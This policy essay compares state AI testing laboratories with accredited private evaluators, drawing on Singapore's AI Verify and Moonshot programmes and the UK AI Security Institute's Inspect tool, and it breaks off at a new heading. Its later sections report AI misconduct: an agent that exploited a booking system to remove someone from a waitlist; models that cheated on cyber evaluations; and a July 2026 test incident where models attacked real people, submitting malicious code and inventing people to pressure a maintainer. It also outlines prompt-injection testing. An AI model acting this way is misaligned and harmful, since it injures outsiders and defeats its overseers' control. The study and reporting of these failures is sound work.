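# Should governments build their own AI testing tools or certify private evaluators?

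## What it means to build, run and certify AI tests

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. It may be a set of exam questions, an attempt by testers to trick the system into producing dangerous output, or a trial with real users. Evaluation is one part of assurance, the process of measuring and communicating whether people can trust an AI system. Assurance also includes audits and certificates. AI companies evaluate their own products, and many governments now want checks that don't rely solely on the companies.

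A government can have AI systems checked in three ways. It can employ engineers and test the systems itself, as the UK AI Security Institute does. It can approve private firms and leave the testing to them. Or it can cite a standard, an agreed written specification usually published by a standards body, and rely on the certifiers who already check other products against such documents.

A single testing arrangement is unlikely to suit both a hospital's AI assistant and a new frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Both need testing before anyone relies on them. The hospital's assistant summarises patient records and answers doctors' questions about doses. It has many competitors, its errors affect the hospital's patients, and a firm with clinical knowledge could test it without access to classified information. The frontier model has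 few rivals. If it can help someone build a biological weapon, the victims will be people who never used it, and the best test for that ability may draw on classified biology.

### Five jobs

The question of who should test AI also combines five separate jobs: writing the test, running it, judging the result, checking the evaluator (the person or body that runs the test and reports on it) and acting on the finding. This division comes largely from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which splits the work into developing a method, collecting evidence and judging it, and treats overseeing auditors and enforcing results as further tasks.

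For the hospital assistant, writing the test might mean collecting several hundred anonymised cases, getting pharmacists to agree on the right dose in each, and packaging the cases as software. Running it means connecting the assistant to that software and recording the answers, which can take a lot of engineering. Judging the results means deciding whether three wrong doses in a hundred are tolerable and whether to run more tests. Somebody then has to check whether the tester was competent. If the result is bad, somebody also has to refuse the product or order the vendor to fix it.

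| Job | Hospital assistant | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test | A standards body, a state agency or a testing firm, with clinicians | A state laboratory where the test needs classified knowledge; otherwise specialist firms, academics or the developer |
| Run the test | A private testing firm, or the hospital on its own records | A state laboratory or government-appointed specialists for tests of the model's internals; private firms for tests through the ordinary interface |
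| Judge the result | A certifier or a regulator | A public body, after hearing the developer |
| Check the evaluator | An accreditation body | A public body for private evaluators; legislators and public auditors for the state laboratory |
| Act on the finding | The hospital, by not buying; a regulator, by ordering withdrawal | The developer, by holding the model back; a regulator, if the law lets it stop a release |

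A government can do one of these jobs without the others. For instance, it can publish a testing toolkit (software and test sets that others use to run evaluations) without testing any products itself. But the jobs are sometimes hard to separate. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that some methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities must be repeatedly adjusted to that model. Whoever writes such a test needs almost as much access to the model as whoever runs it, and someone who judges the result without knowing how the test was developed may misread the score.

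The term "third-party" can also mislead. The field's official vocabulary, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2020), reserves it for a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. It gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, because they represent users, so strictly speaking a regulator's laboratory would not be a third party. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control does first-party work, just as the provider's own staff would, so an outside firm that tests a frontier model under the developer's control would not be a third party either.

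### The chain of approval

Suppose the government leaves testing the hospital assistant to private firms. The hospital's manager then needs a reason to trust the firm that tests it, and accreditation, long used in other industries, provides one. ISO and IEC publish a standard for testing firms. An accreditation body checks a firm against that standard and, if satisfied, accredits it for a defined scope of work. The firm tests the assistant and writes a report. A certifier, which may itself be accredited, can then use the report to decide whether the assistant meets the requirements for certification.

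Three standards recur in debates about AI:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing laboratories: ISO/IEC (2017) set requirements in it for their competence, impartiality and consistent operation.
- ISO/IEC 17065 contains similar requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services, according to DIN, the German standards institute.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide or use AI: ISO/IEC (2023) set out in it how they should establish, maintain and keep improving a system for managing AI.

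A laboratory or a product certifier seeks accreditation under the standard for its trade. An AI company seeks certification under 42001, from a certifier that must itself follow standard 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A 42001 certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, not any one model. The vendor of the hospital assistant could hold a valid certificate even if the assistant still confused milligrams with micrograms.

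Accreditation usually comes from a national body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or Cofrac in France. ISO does not certify anyone itself, and it notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. A law can, however, require assessors to be accredited before they do the work. Governments can also authorise private assessors directly, which is called designation. The EU's "notified bodies", which assess medical devices before sale, are designated, as are the "independent verification organizations" in American state bills.

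ISO/IEC define certification as a third party's statement that an object, such as a product, fulfils specified requirements. Accreditation is a third party's statement that the body doing the checking is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks. News reports confuse the two. The headline of Roy Choudhury (2026), *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, uses the wrong term, though the article correctly describes a scheme to accredit firms that test AI. A reader of the headline could easily conclude that Singapore vouches for the AI that these firms test. The scheme's operator, AI Verify Foundation, states in *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* that accreditation means a firm has shown competence within a documented scope of risks, and does not guarantee that any system is safe. The firm's assessment also covers a system only as it was when tested, so it would not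 cover an update to the hospital assistant a month later.

An accreditation body can establish that an AI testing laboratory keeps good records and employs competent people, but it also needs an agreed method against which to assess their work. The first international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, was still a proposal in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Singapore's scheme instead assesses firms against guidelines that a state agency wrote. That may be enough for a hospital assistant, but test methods for frontier models change with each generation, and no finished standard exists yet.

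### Who does what in other industries

Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine existing oversight systems, eight of them American: airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms. They scored the conditions in each industry as high, medium or low, and compared the scores with how much of the auditing public bodies did. (An audit is a check of a company's claims, controls or systems against stated criteria; Stein and colleagues stretch the word to cover evaluations as well.)

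Public bodies took a larger part in audits where four conditions held: the audit exposed sensitive information, verifying a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and third parties could be seriously harmed. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". In aviation, where criticality is high, public bodies are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the state only judges the private bodies. The number of companies also matters, because a public body can keep up with a few large firms but not with every maker of radio devices.

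They derive a three-step procedure from this. A government first asks how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body should conduct it or appoint the auditor. If not, the government asks who already has the staff, skill and access to do the work efficiently, and then chooses the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For the frontier model, the procedure divides the work by type of test. Public bodies should take part directly in tests for critical risks, above all in "white-box" and "gray-box" tests, in which the evaluator sees all or some of the model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight can handle most audits of the company's governance and security, as well as "black-box" benchmarks, in which the evaluator only sends in questions and scores the answers. In early 2024, Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that running standard benchmarks on one highly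 critical model would take one to three people a week, while red-teaming by weapons experts (a deliberate search for dangerous abilities) would take ten to a hundred people a month. They concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing.

The hospital assistant is harder to classify. Stein and colleagues left audits of AI products out of their recommendations, but medical software is one of their nine cases, and its scores are mixed. Two favour public testing: verification is costly, since it can require experiments in the place of use, and the potential for harm is rated high. The other two favour private testing, because the information is hardly sensitive and the market has many firms. It seems sensible for a public body to set the requirements and make the final decision where a wrong answer could injure someone, while private testers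 run the routine tests. An assistant that only drafts appointment letters would need less oversight.

The scores deserve limited weight. Stein and colleagues recorded who does what in each of the nine systems, and assumed that oversight works when the type of auditor matches the conditions of the industry. They did not measure whether any of the systems works well, so a country that copied the pattern could be copying a mistake. The measurements are also crude. For harm, they used the UK's National Risk Register, where the closest entry they found for medical software was an accident with dangerous goods. They scored medical software as high and online platforms as low, although the two entries they used have the same ratings for impact and likelihood. The ranking of industries is therefore much less secure than the four conditions, which still make a good checklist because each gives a separate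 reason to want an evaluator with public powers and no customer to please.

In several of the industries covered by the study, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies first learned through continued access to companies' information, then wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work. If AI follows the same course, direct government testing may be a step towards a private market.

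### Who should write the test

Thurnherr and colleagues take up the first job only. They describe four routes by which an evaluation can come into being:

- A state institute writes it alone. This protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does nothing for the growth of private expertise.
- A state institute writes it with contractors, which adds specialist skill and the cost of coordination.
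- Outside groups write it with grants from public bodies, foundations or AI companies. They can experiment and repeat one another's work, and the state has less control over quality.
- The AI company writes it. No one knows the model better, and no one has more to gain from an easy test.

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among the routes, although its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise it demands, whether the information is secret, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the test writer's own incentives favour preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access it requires, its cost, the technical skill involved, and how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works. Using these criteria, a government first works out who is able to write the test, then asks which of those candidates would be quickest and which is independent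 enough given the stakes. If a capable candidate has the wrong incentives, the decision depends on whether a public body would notice a bad test.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria to two tests for biological weapons, and find that a frontier model needs both state and outside testers for the same danger. The first test measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. It uses deep access to the model and possibly classified information, so state institutes should write it in-house. The second measures whether the model helps people by explaining unclassified material, and compares how well volunteers do with and without the model. This test needs biologists but no classified information or special access, so the state should fund several outside groups, and perhaps require AI companies to write verifiable tests of their own.

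The criteria are easy to apply to the hospital assistant. Testing it requires clinical expertise, which hospitals and private firms have, and no classified information. Even the vendor could write a first version of the test, because a public body or a rival laboratory can rerun a set of dosing questions and check the answers. Urgency could further favor whoever is ready first.

The close agreement between the two frameworks is weak evidence for either, because Thurnherr and colleagues adapted theirs from Stein and colleagues, and three people worked on both. Some of the people who wrote the memo also worked at evaluation organisations, such as Apollo Research, which might gain from public grants to outside groups. Their worry about relying on the state alone is still fair, because a country with no other evaluators loses its tests if the government cuts its institute's budget.

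### Four measures

Any division of the five jobs can fail in practice, and four measures help show how well one is working. Capacity is whether the evaluator has enough skilled people, money, computing power and access to the system. Speed is how long it takes to write and run a new test, which matters because results for last year's frontier model are of little use to anyone deciding about this year's. Independence is freedom from control by those with a stake in the result. Capture is the loss of that independence, when an evaluator or regulator favours the interests of the companies it checks or the politicians above it. A private tester that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a state laboratory that answers to a minister can come under political pressure.

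Recognition abroad is whether other countries accept the result. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes mutual recognition agreements, under which countries formally accept the results of each other's testing, inspection, certification or accreditation. With such an agreement, the vendor of the hospital assistant could need only one round of tests instead of one for each country where it sells.

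## Singapore: government toolkits, then accredited testing firms

Singapore's government has concentrated on products like the hospital assistant. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that develops the country's digital economy, first gave companies free tools to test their own AI, then paired companies with outside testers. In October 2026 it announced the first testing firms accredited by its non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation. All of this is voluntary. A separate body, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, handles most of the work on frontier models.

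### From a checklist to test software

The series began with AI Verify. Its testing framework is a checklist of good practice built around 11 principles of AI governance, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The checklist recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms, as well as testing for bias. A hospital could agree to both and still not know which questions to ask its AI assistant, how many to ask, or what score to accept.

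Some of the questions came from Project Moonshot, which IMDA released as an open beta on 31 May 2024. *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2024) describes it as one of the first open-source tools to combine benchmarks with red-teaming for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam, with a fixed set of prompts, a scoring rule and a marker, which can be simple software, another model or a person. In red-teaming, the tester adapts to the system's answers and can find weaknesses that the prewritten questions miss.

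AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how a benchmark run works. The user connects an application to Moonshot with an access key, picks a "cookbook" (a bundle of tests for one risk) and chooses how many prompts to send. Moonshot sends the prompts, collects the answers and passes any open-ended ones to a second language model for judging. Moonshot then converts the score into a grade from A to E. The user can download a report and a file of every prompt, answer and mark. The foundation advises using the grades mainly to compare applications or versions, and lets users decide what is acceptable. Developers can also build Moonshot into the automated process that checks and releases new code, according to IMDA's *moonshot cicd*, so a vendor could repeat the tests after each update.

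AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the test sets for four risks. The main ones are:

| Risk | Test sets | Prompts | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false or invented statements) | General knowledge in 57 subjects; facts about Singapore | 17,487; 276 | Answer key |
| Undesirable content | Crime, hate, self-harm and other hazards; sensitive situations in Singapore | 25 or 100 per hazard; 59 | A language model trained to spot unsafe answers |
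| Data disclosure | Requests for private information | 100 | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model |
| Adversarial prompts | Attempts to override the application's instructions | 251 | GPT-4o |

The hallucination tests consist of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but IMDA itself warns that multiple-choice questions alone give no meaningful result for a chatbot that converses freely. For example, an assistant could score well on general knowledge and still misread a patient's chart.

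### The hospital assistant and the four risks

The Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines that helps companies design tests for their own applications. In May 2025, IMDA published a draft covering the four risks in the table, according to its *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025). It published version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented. A company first decides which risks matter and what score counts as a pass. It then tests the application as a whole and examines its components to find the cause of a failure or faults hidden by a correct answer.

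For the hospital assistant, hallucination is the obvious place to start. IMDA suggests breaking a long answer into single claims and comparing them with a reference answer, which gives two scores:

- Precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- Completeness = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the reference

Suppose a doctor's summary of a patient's history contains ten facts. The assistant's summary makes eight claims, six of them correct, so its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. Both measures give a penicillin allergy the same weight as the date of the last appointment, so clinicians have to say in advance which omissions would make a summary unusable. If the assistant gets a dose wrong, testers can check whether it retrieved the wrong guideline or misread the right one.

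To test for undesirable content, the hospital would send prompts about subjects such as suicide and violent crime. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, IMDA recommends a threshold of zero failures on the benchmark. It also recommends measuring whether the application refuses too often. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know the toxic dose, and an assistant that refuses to discuss it could endanger the patient.

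Tests for data disclosure (called "data leakage" in version 1.0) depend on what data the application can access, so public benchmarks are of limited help. The hospital would write prompts to try to extract one patient's record while asking about another, then measure what leaks, how often, and how much effort it took. IMDA suggests that leakage could be less of a concern for its example medical chatbot because only staff use it, though it still advises simple tests. That seems too relaxed for a hospital, where most staff have no reason to read most patients' records.

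An adversarial prompt can be a user's instruction to ignore the safety rules or an instruction hidden in a document the assistant will read, such as a referral letter. The hospital would try both, and could then remove the filter that screens incoming text and repeat the attacks to see how much protection the filter gives.

Version 1.0 added a fifth risk, bias in decision making. To check for it, the tester might change a patient's sex or ethnicity, keep the symptoms the same, and see whether the assistant recommends a different level of care.

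IMDA sets no universal passing mark. It advises companies to choose thresholds before testing, so that they can't quietly change them afterwards, and suggests comparing results with human performance or an earlier version of the system. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes question calls for an investigation whatever the overall score. The hospital would set its own threshold, and nothing in the Starter Kit would stop it from choosing a lenient one if it were under pressure to launch the assistant.

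A test can also miss failures because it is too small. IMDA recommends a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant with a 1% chance of failing on each prompt would therefore get through a 200-prompt test without a failure about 13% of the time.

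IMDA also says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. It took this figure from an article by Guardrails AI, a testing firm, but the figure is too low. By the same formula, 10,000 prompts would reveal such a fault only 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

### Testing applications instead of models

Much of the Starter Kit came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. They believed that most AI testing had focused on model safety, while hospitals, banks and airports use applications. An application combines a model with databases, instructions and other software, and any of these can fail.

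AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations and firms were based in Singapore, and the others came from eight other places. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. Checks of a company's paperwork did not count. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases. A hospital could manage that much work, but tests of that size will miss rare errors.

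Testers seldom found ready-made questions useful, and used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. They simulated unusual situations for ten and used application-specific data for nine. Thirteen of the 17 groups had trouble finding or generating suitable data. A toolkit like Moonshot can therefore save work on risks that many applications share, but someone still has to work with a pharmacist to write the dosing questions.

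Changi General Hospital's application shows why the distinction between model and application matters. It summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up checks based on medical guidelines. The first tests compared its final output with an expert's. Softserve, the testing firm, then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model extracted from the reports with the expert's list. The other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to find what the application should have recommended. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in the later step, which a general medical exam for the underlying model could not have located.

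Almost all the testers used language models as judges because human marking is slow and expensive. The foundation concluded that these judges need careful prompts and regular comparison with human experts.

The pilot gives good evidence that outside firms can test applications at modest cost, but very little about how well they do it. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it left IMDA and the foundation unable to count how many applications failed or how many faults the testers missed. The pilot also did not measure whether two firms would reach the same result on the same application. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but one attacked it with adversarial prompts while the other simulated ordinary travellers. Participants asked for standards that would make results consistent between testers.

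In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The tests do not give the application regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the programme, including the pilot, had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. In the latest group, Guardrails AI tested another chatbot from Changi General Hospital, which answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. This chatbot closely resembles the hospital assistant.

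### Accrediting the testers

A hospital outside the Sandbox still had to find a competent tester by itself. On 18 May 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP). Teo said that when the government urges companies to test their AI, they naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" (Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). The foundation's explanation was that nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm and that specialised testers were scarce, according to Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026). Testing firms also wanted accreditation. During the pilot, Miguel Fernandes of Resaro argued that it would help ensure a common standard.

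AI Verify Foundation sets these rules:

- **Technical skill.** The firm states which testing services it offers, and the foundation checks them against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. Firms that sell only testing software do not qualify.
- **The business.** The foundation examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work. The firm must also commit to business activity in Singapore.
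- **Cost and duration.** Application and accreditation are free. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply for renewal and meet any new requirements.

In its warning about the limits of accreditation, the foundation also states that the assessment does not cover newly emerging risks or problems that arise from connecting to another company's system. Such connections could matter a great deal to a hospital, whose assistant may need to use a different vendor's records system. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

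The foundation planned to open applications in the third quarter of 2026 and seems to have roughly kept to that schedule. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. They had applied and passed within five months of the programme's announcement. Ng stressed that no firm is accredited for every type of AI system (*'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, AsiaOne, 2026), so a hospital would need to check a firm's scope before hiring it.

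On the same day, Ng announced a second Starter Kit, for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. Testers using this kit check whether an agent reached the right outcome, which tools it used, what data it opened and whether it respected its permissions. A tester who checked only the outcome might pass an agent like the one Ng described, which was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist.

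The kit for agents came nine months after version 1.0 of the first kit, and by then companies were using agents widely enough to produce a string of such incidents. A firm that has proved its skill against the first kit has not necessarily shown that it can test an agent. Annual renewal at least lets the foundation regularly raise the requirements.

### One agency in several roles

IMDA writes the guidelines. Its subsidiary develops Moonshot, helps run the Sandbox, introduces testing firms to possible customers and decides which firms to accredit. IMDA also builds AI. It developed GPT-Legal, which summarises court judgments and answers legal questions, with the Singapore Academy of Law. IMDA has also worked with Resaro, a testing firm that the subsidiary later accredited. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how IMDA, Resaro and Singapore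 Airlines tested the airline's search assistant and developed a method for others to use.

All five accredited firms took part in the pilot. Together they tested, or helped to test, nine of the pilot's 17 applications and nine of the 13 in the Sandbox's latest group. The foundation therefore already knew the firms well when it assessed them, and could consider their past work as well as their paperwork, which is useful when experts are scarce. It also charges no fee for accreditation, which removes one common reason for leniency.

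But the foundation has other reasons to be lenient. It wants a larger testing market, and a long list of accredited firms looks like success. Removing a firm would reflect badly on the programme that accredited it. The firms' experience also went into the guidelines that the foundation now uses to judge them, so a newcomer with a different but equally good method could be at a disadvantage.

Nothing suggests that the foundation has favoured anyone, and the simplest explanation for the first list is that few firms have done this kind of work. But outsiders have little information to check its decisions against. The foundation could publish the number of applicants it rejects, or have every applicant test the same AI application with planted faults and report how many each firm finds. Singapore could also move the decision to another agency, such as Enterprise Singapore, which already leads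 an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. However, Enterprise Singapore promotes local businesses, so it is not disinterested either.

Requiring firms to commit to business in Singapore makes more sense as economic policy than as a test of competence, because a firm with no business there could be just as good at finding a dosing error. Md Nur describes a strategy in which Singapore, unable to match larger countries' spending on computing power, uses clear rules, testing methods and institutions to attract companies.

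### From domestic guidelines to an international standard

Singapore is also trying to get its methods adopted abroad. In April 2026 it hosted a meeting of the ISO/IEC committee for AI standards, attended by delegates from more than 35 national bodies. The agenda included Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, the two methods that Moonshot combines. Enterprise Singapore says the proposed standard builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and experience from the Sandbox. It is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

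Testers asked for common standards during the pilot. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted them so that results from different tools and vendors would be comparable. An international standard would also give AI TAP the agreed method it lacks. Firms that already follow the Starter Kit would have less to change than their foreign competitors if other national bodies keep most of Singapore's approach. IMDA has made that more likely by aligning the kit with existing frameworks, including one from NIST, the American standards agency.

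Agreement on methods would not settle what counts as a pass. If the standard follows the Starter Kit on this point, each organisation will choose its own threshold. Two hospitals in different countries could then get identical scores for the same assistant, and one could deploy it while the other rejected it.

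## The United Kingdom: a state laboratory beside a private market

The British government tests the most capable AI models itself and leaves most other AI products to private firms. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI; until February 2025, the AI Safety Institute) tests frontier models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is trying to build a market of firms that can assess other AI products, such as the hospital assistant.

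### Money, staff and access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that in mid-2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. That October the government announced a further £120 million, nearly twice the institute's annual budget, for its testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

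The institute often receives new models before release, but only because developers agree to share them. It has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They cite a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked frontier companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, long enough for a developer to release a model the institute has never seen.

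UK AISI also leaves it to developers to act on its findings. According to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers but hopes to develop good practice with them that could later inform formal standards.

Some developers help fund the institute's research grants. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and Microsoft also contributed. The project is UK AISI's grant programme for research on making AI systems act as intended, and by February 2026 it had £27 million and was funding 60 projects. The grants are separate from the institute's testing, but a tester that depends on a company for both models and grant money has reason to stay on good terms with it. UK AISI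 has still published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, including one in September 2026.

### Recent results

Much of the AI Security Institute's published work concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026 the institute reported that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how soon a dangerous ability controlled by a few companies will be available to everyone.

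The institute also found that its results depend on how much computing power it lets a model use. Raising the limit changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents could solve. A private firm on a small budget could therefore miss an ability that a better-funded laboratory would find.

Other tests look at how models behave. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported on tests of whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research, and found no confirmed instances. In simulations reported in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build on, more often than the company's earlier models had. In October the institute published work on open-weight models of proteins, which found that removing dangerous material from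 their training data was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

Because UK AISI is part of a ministry, it can take its findings directly to the prime minister. On 29 November its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although they called this highly uncertain. The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies, as Byrne records in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).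 He also offered the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Few private evaluators could get this much attention from a prime minister, but an institute so close to ministers may find it hard to publish something that embarrasses them.

### Inspect

UK AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it as open source in April 2024, so anyone can use and change it for free. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts, plus a fourth for systems that can run commands or use other software. The same structure works for a frontier model and for the hospital assistant:

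| Part | Cyber test of a frontier model | Dosing test of the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset: the test cases and, usually, the right answers | Tasks that each ask the model to find a secret code in a simulated network | Several hundred patient cases with doses that pharmacists have agreed |
| Solver: the procedure that gets an answer | Lets the model run commands, read the output and try again until it succeeds or reaches a limit | Sends each case and records the reply |
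| Scorer: the marking rule | Checks whether the model returned the right code | Compares the doses, and asks a second language model to mark longer explanations |
| Sandbox: an isolated computing environment | Runs the model's commands away from the tester's own systems | Holds a dummy records system, if the assistant can open patient files |

Because the parts are separate, a tester can run last year's dataset on a new model, or keep the model and change the solver. A model will usually score higher with a solver that allows fifty attempts than with one that allows a single attempt, so two firms using the same dataset can get different results. Anyone comparing their reports needs to know the settings as well as the scores.

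UK AISI has added to Inspect over time, releasing dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024, a toolkit for building sandboxes in August 2025, and later a tool for analysing the long records that agents produce. In June 2026 it released parts of the other software its researchers use. Inspect is harder to use than Singapore's Moonshot because it requires some programming, but it suits tests that nobody has written before.

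Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A new testing firm can therefore start with software that a state laboratory developed and British taxpayers paid for, and rivals can rerun its tests more easily if they also use Inspect. But an error in Inspect could affect many evaluators at once, and they all depend to some extent on UK AISI to maintain it.

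Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard. They argue that this would favour British firms, which could hire people trained on Inspect and work with the team that improves it. That advantage is probably small, since a competitor in California can download the same software on the same day.

### The July 2026 incident

A sandbox protects the tester's own systems, but it doesn't protect anyone else if the tester gives the model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute gave a model this access in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* describes the consequences.

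The institute was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It left the internet on because a real attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

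Unauthorised actions were rare across the models as a whole, but not for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

The actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute published its account a week later and listed several mistakes of its own:

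- It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- Nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.
- The instructions did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone.
- In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because models also broke the rules in runs with adequate instructions.

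On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it was a reason to check what else the models could reach.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause shows a weakness of relying on one state laboratory. Regardless of its funding, Britain's main evaluator could not run some of its most important tests for about two months.

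On 23 October UK AISI published a second investigation, into the model's behaviour, and summarised it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the original test as a simulation and studied the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning suggests it believes it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could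 dismiss almost any bad result from a laboratory.

UK AISI was unusually open about the accident. It named the models, counted the actions and admitted its errors within days, whereas a private firm might have been less open for fear of losing customers. But UK AISI was investigating itself, and it called the test a "controlled evaluation", which seems inaccurate given that a member of the public had to stop the worst action. In August it planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, though the two were still working out the scope. An independent review matters because few outsiders have the skill or access to check a state laboratory's account of its own accident.

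### DSIT's plan for private firms

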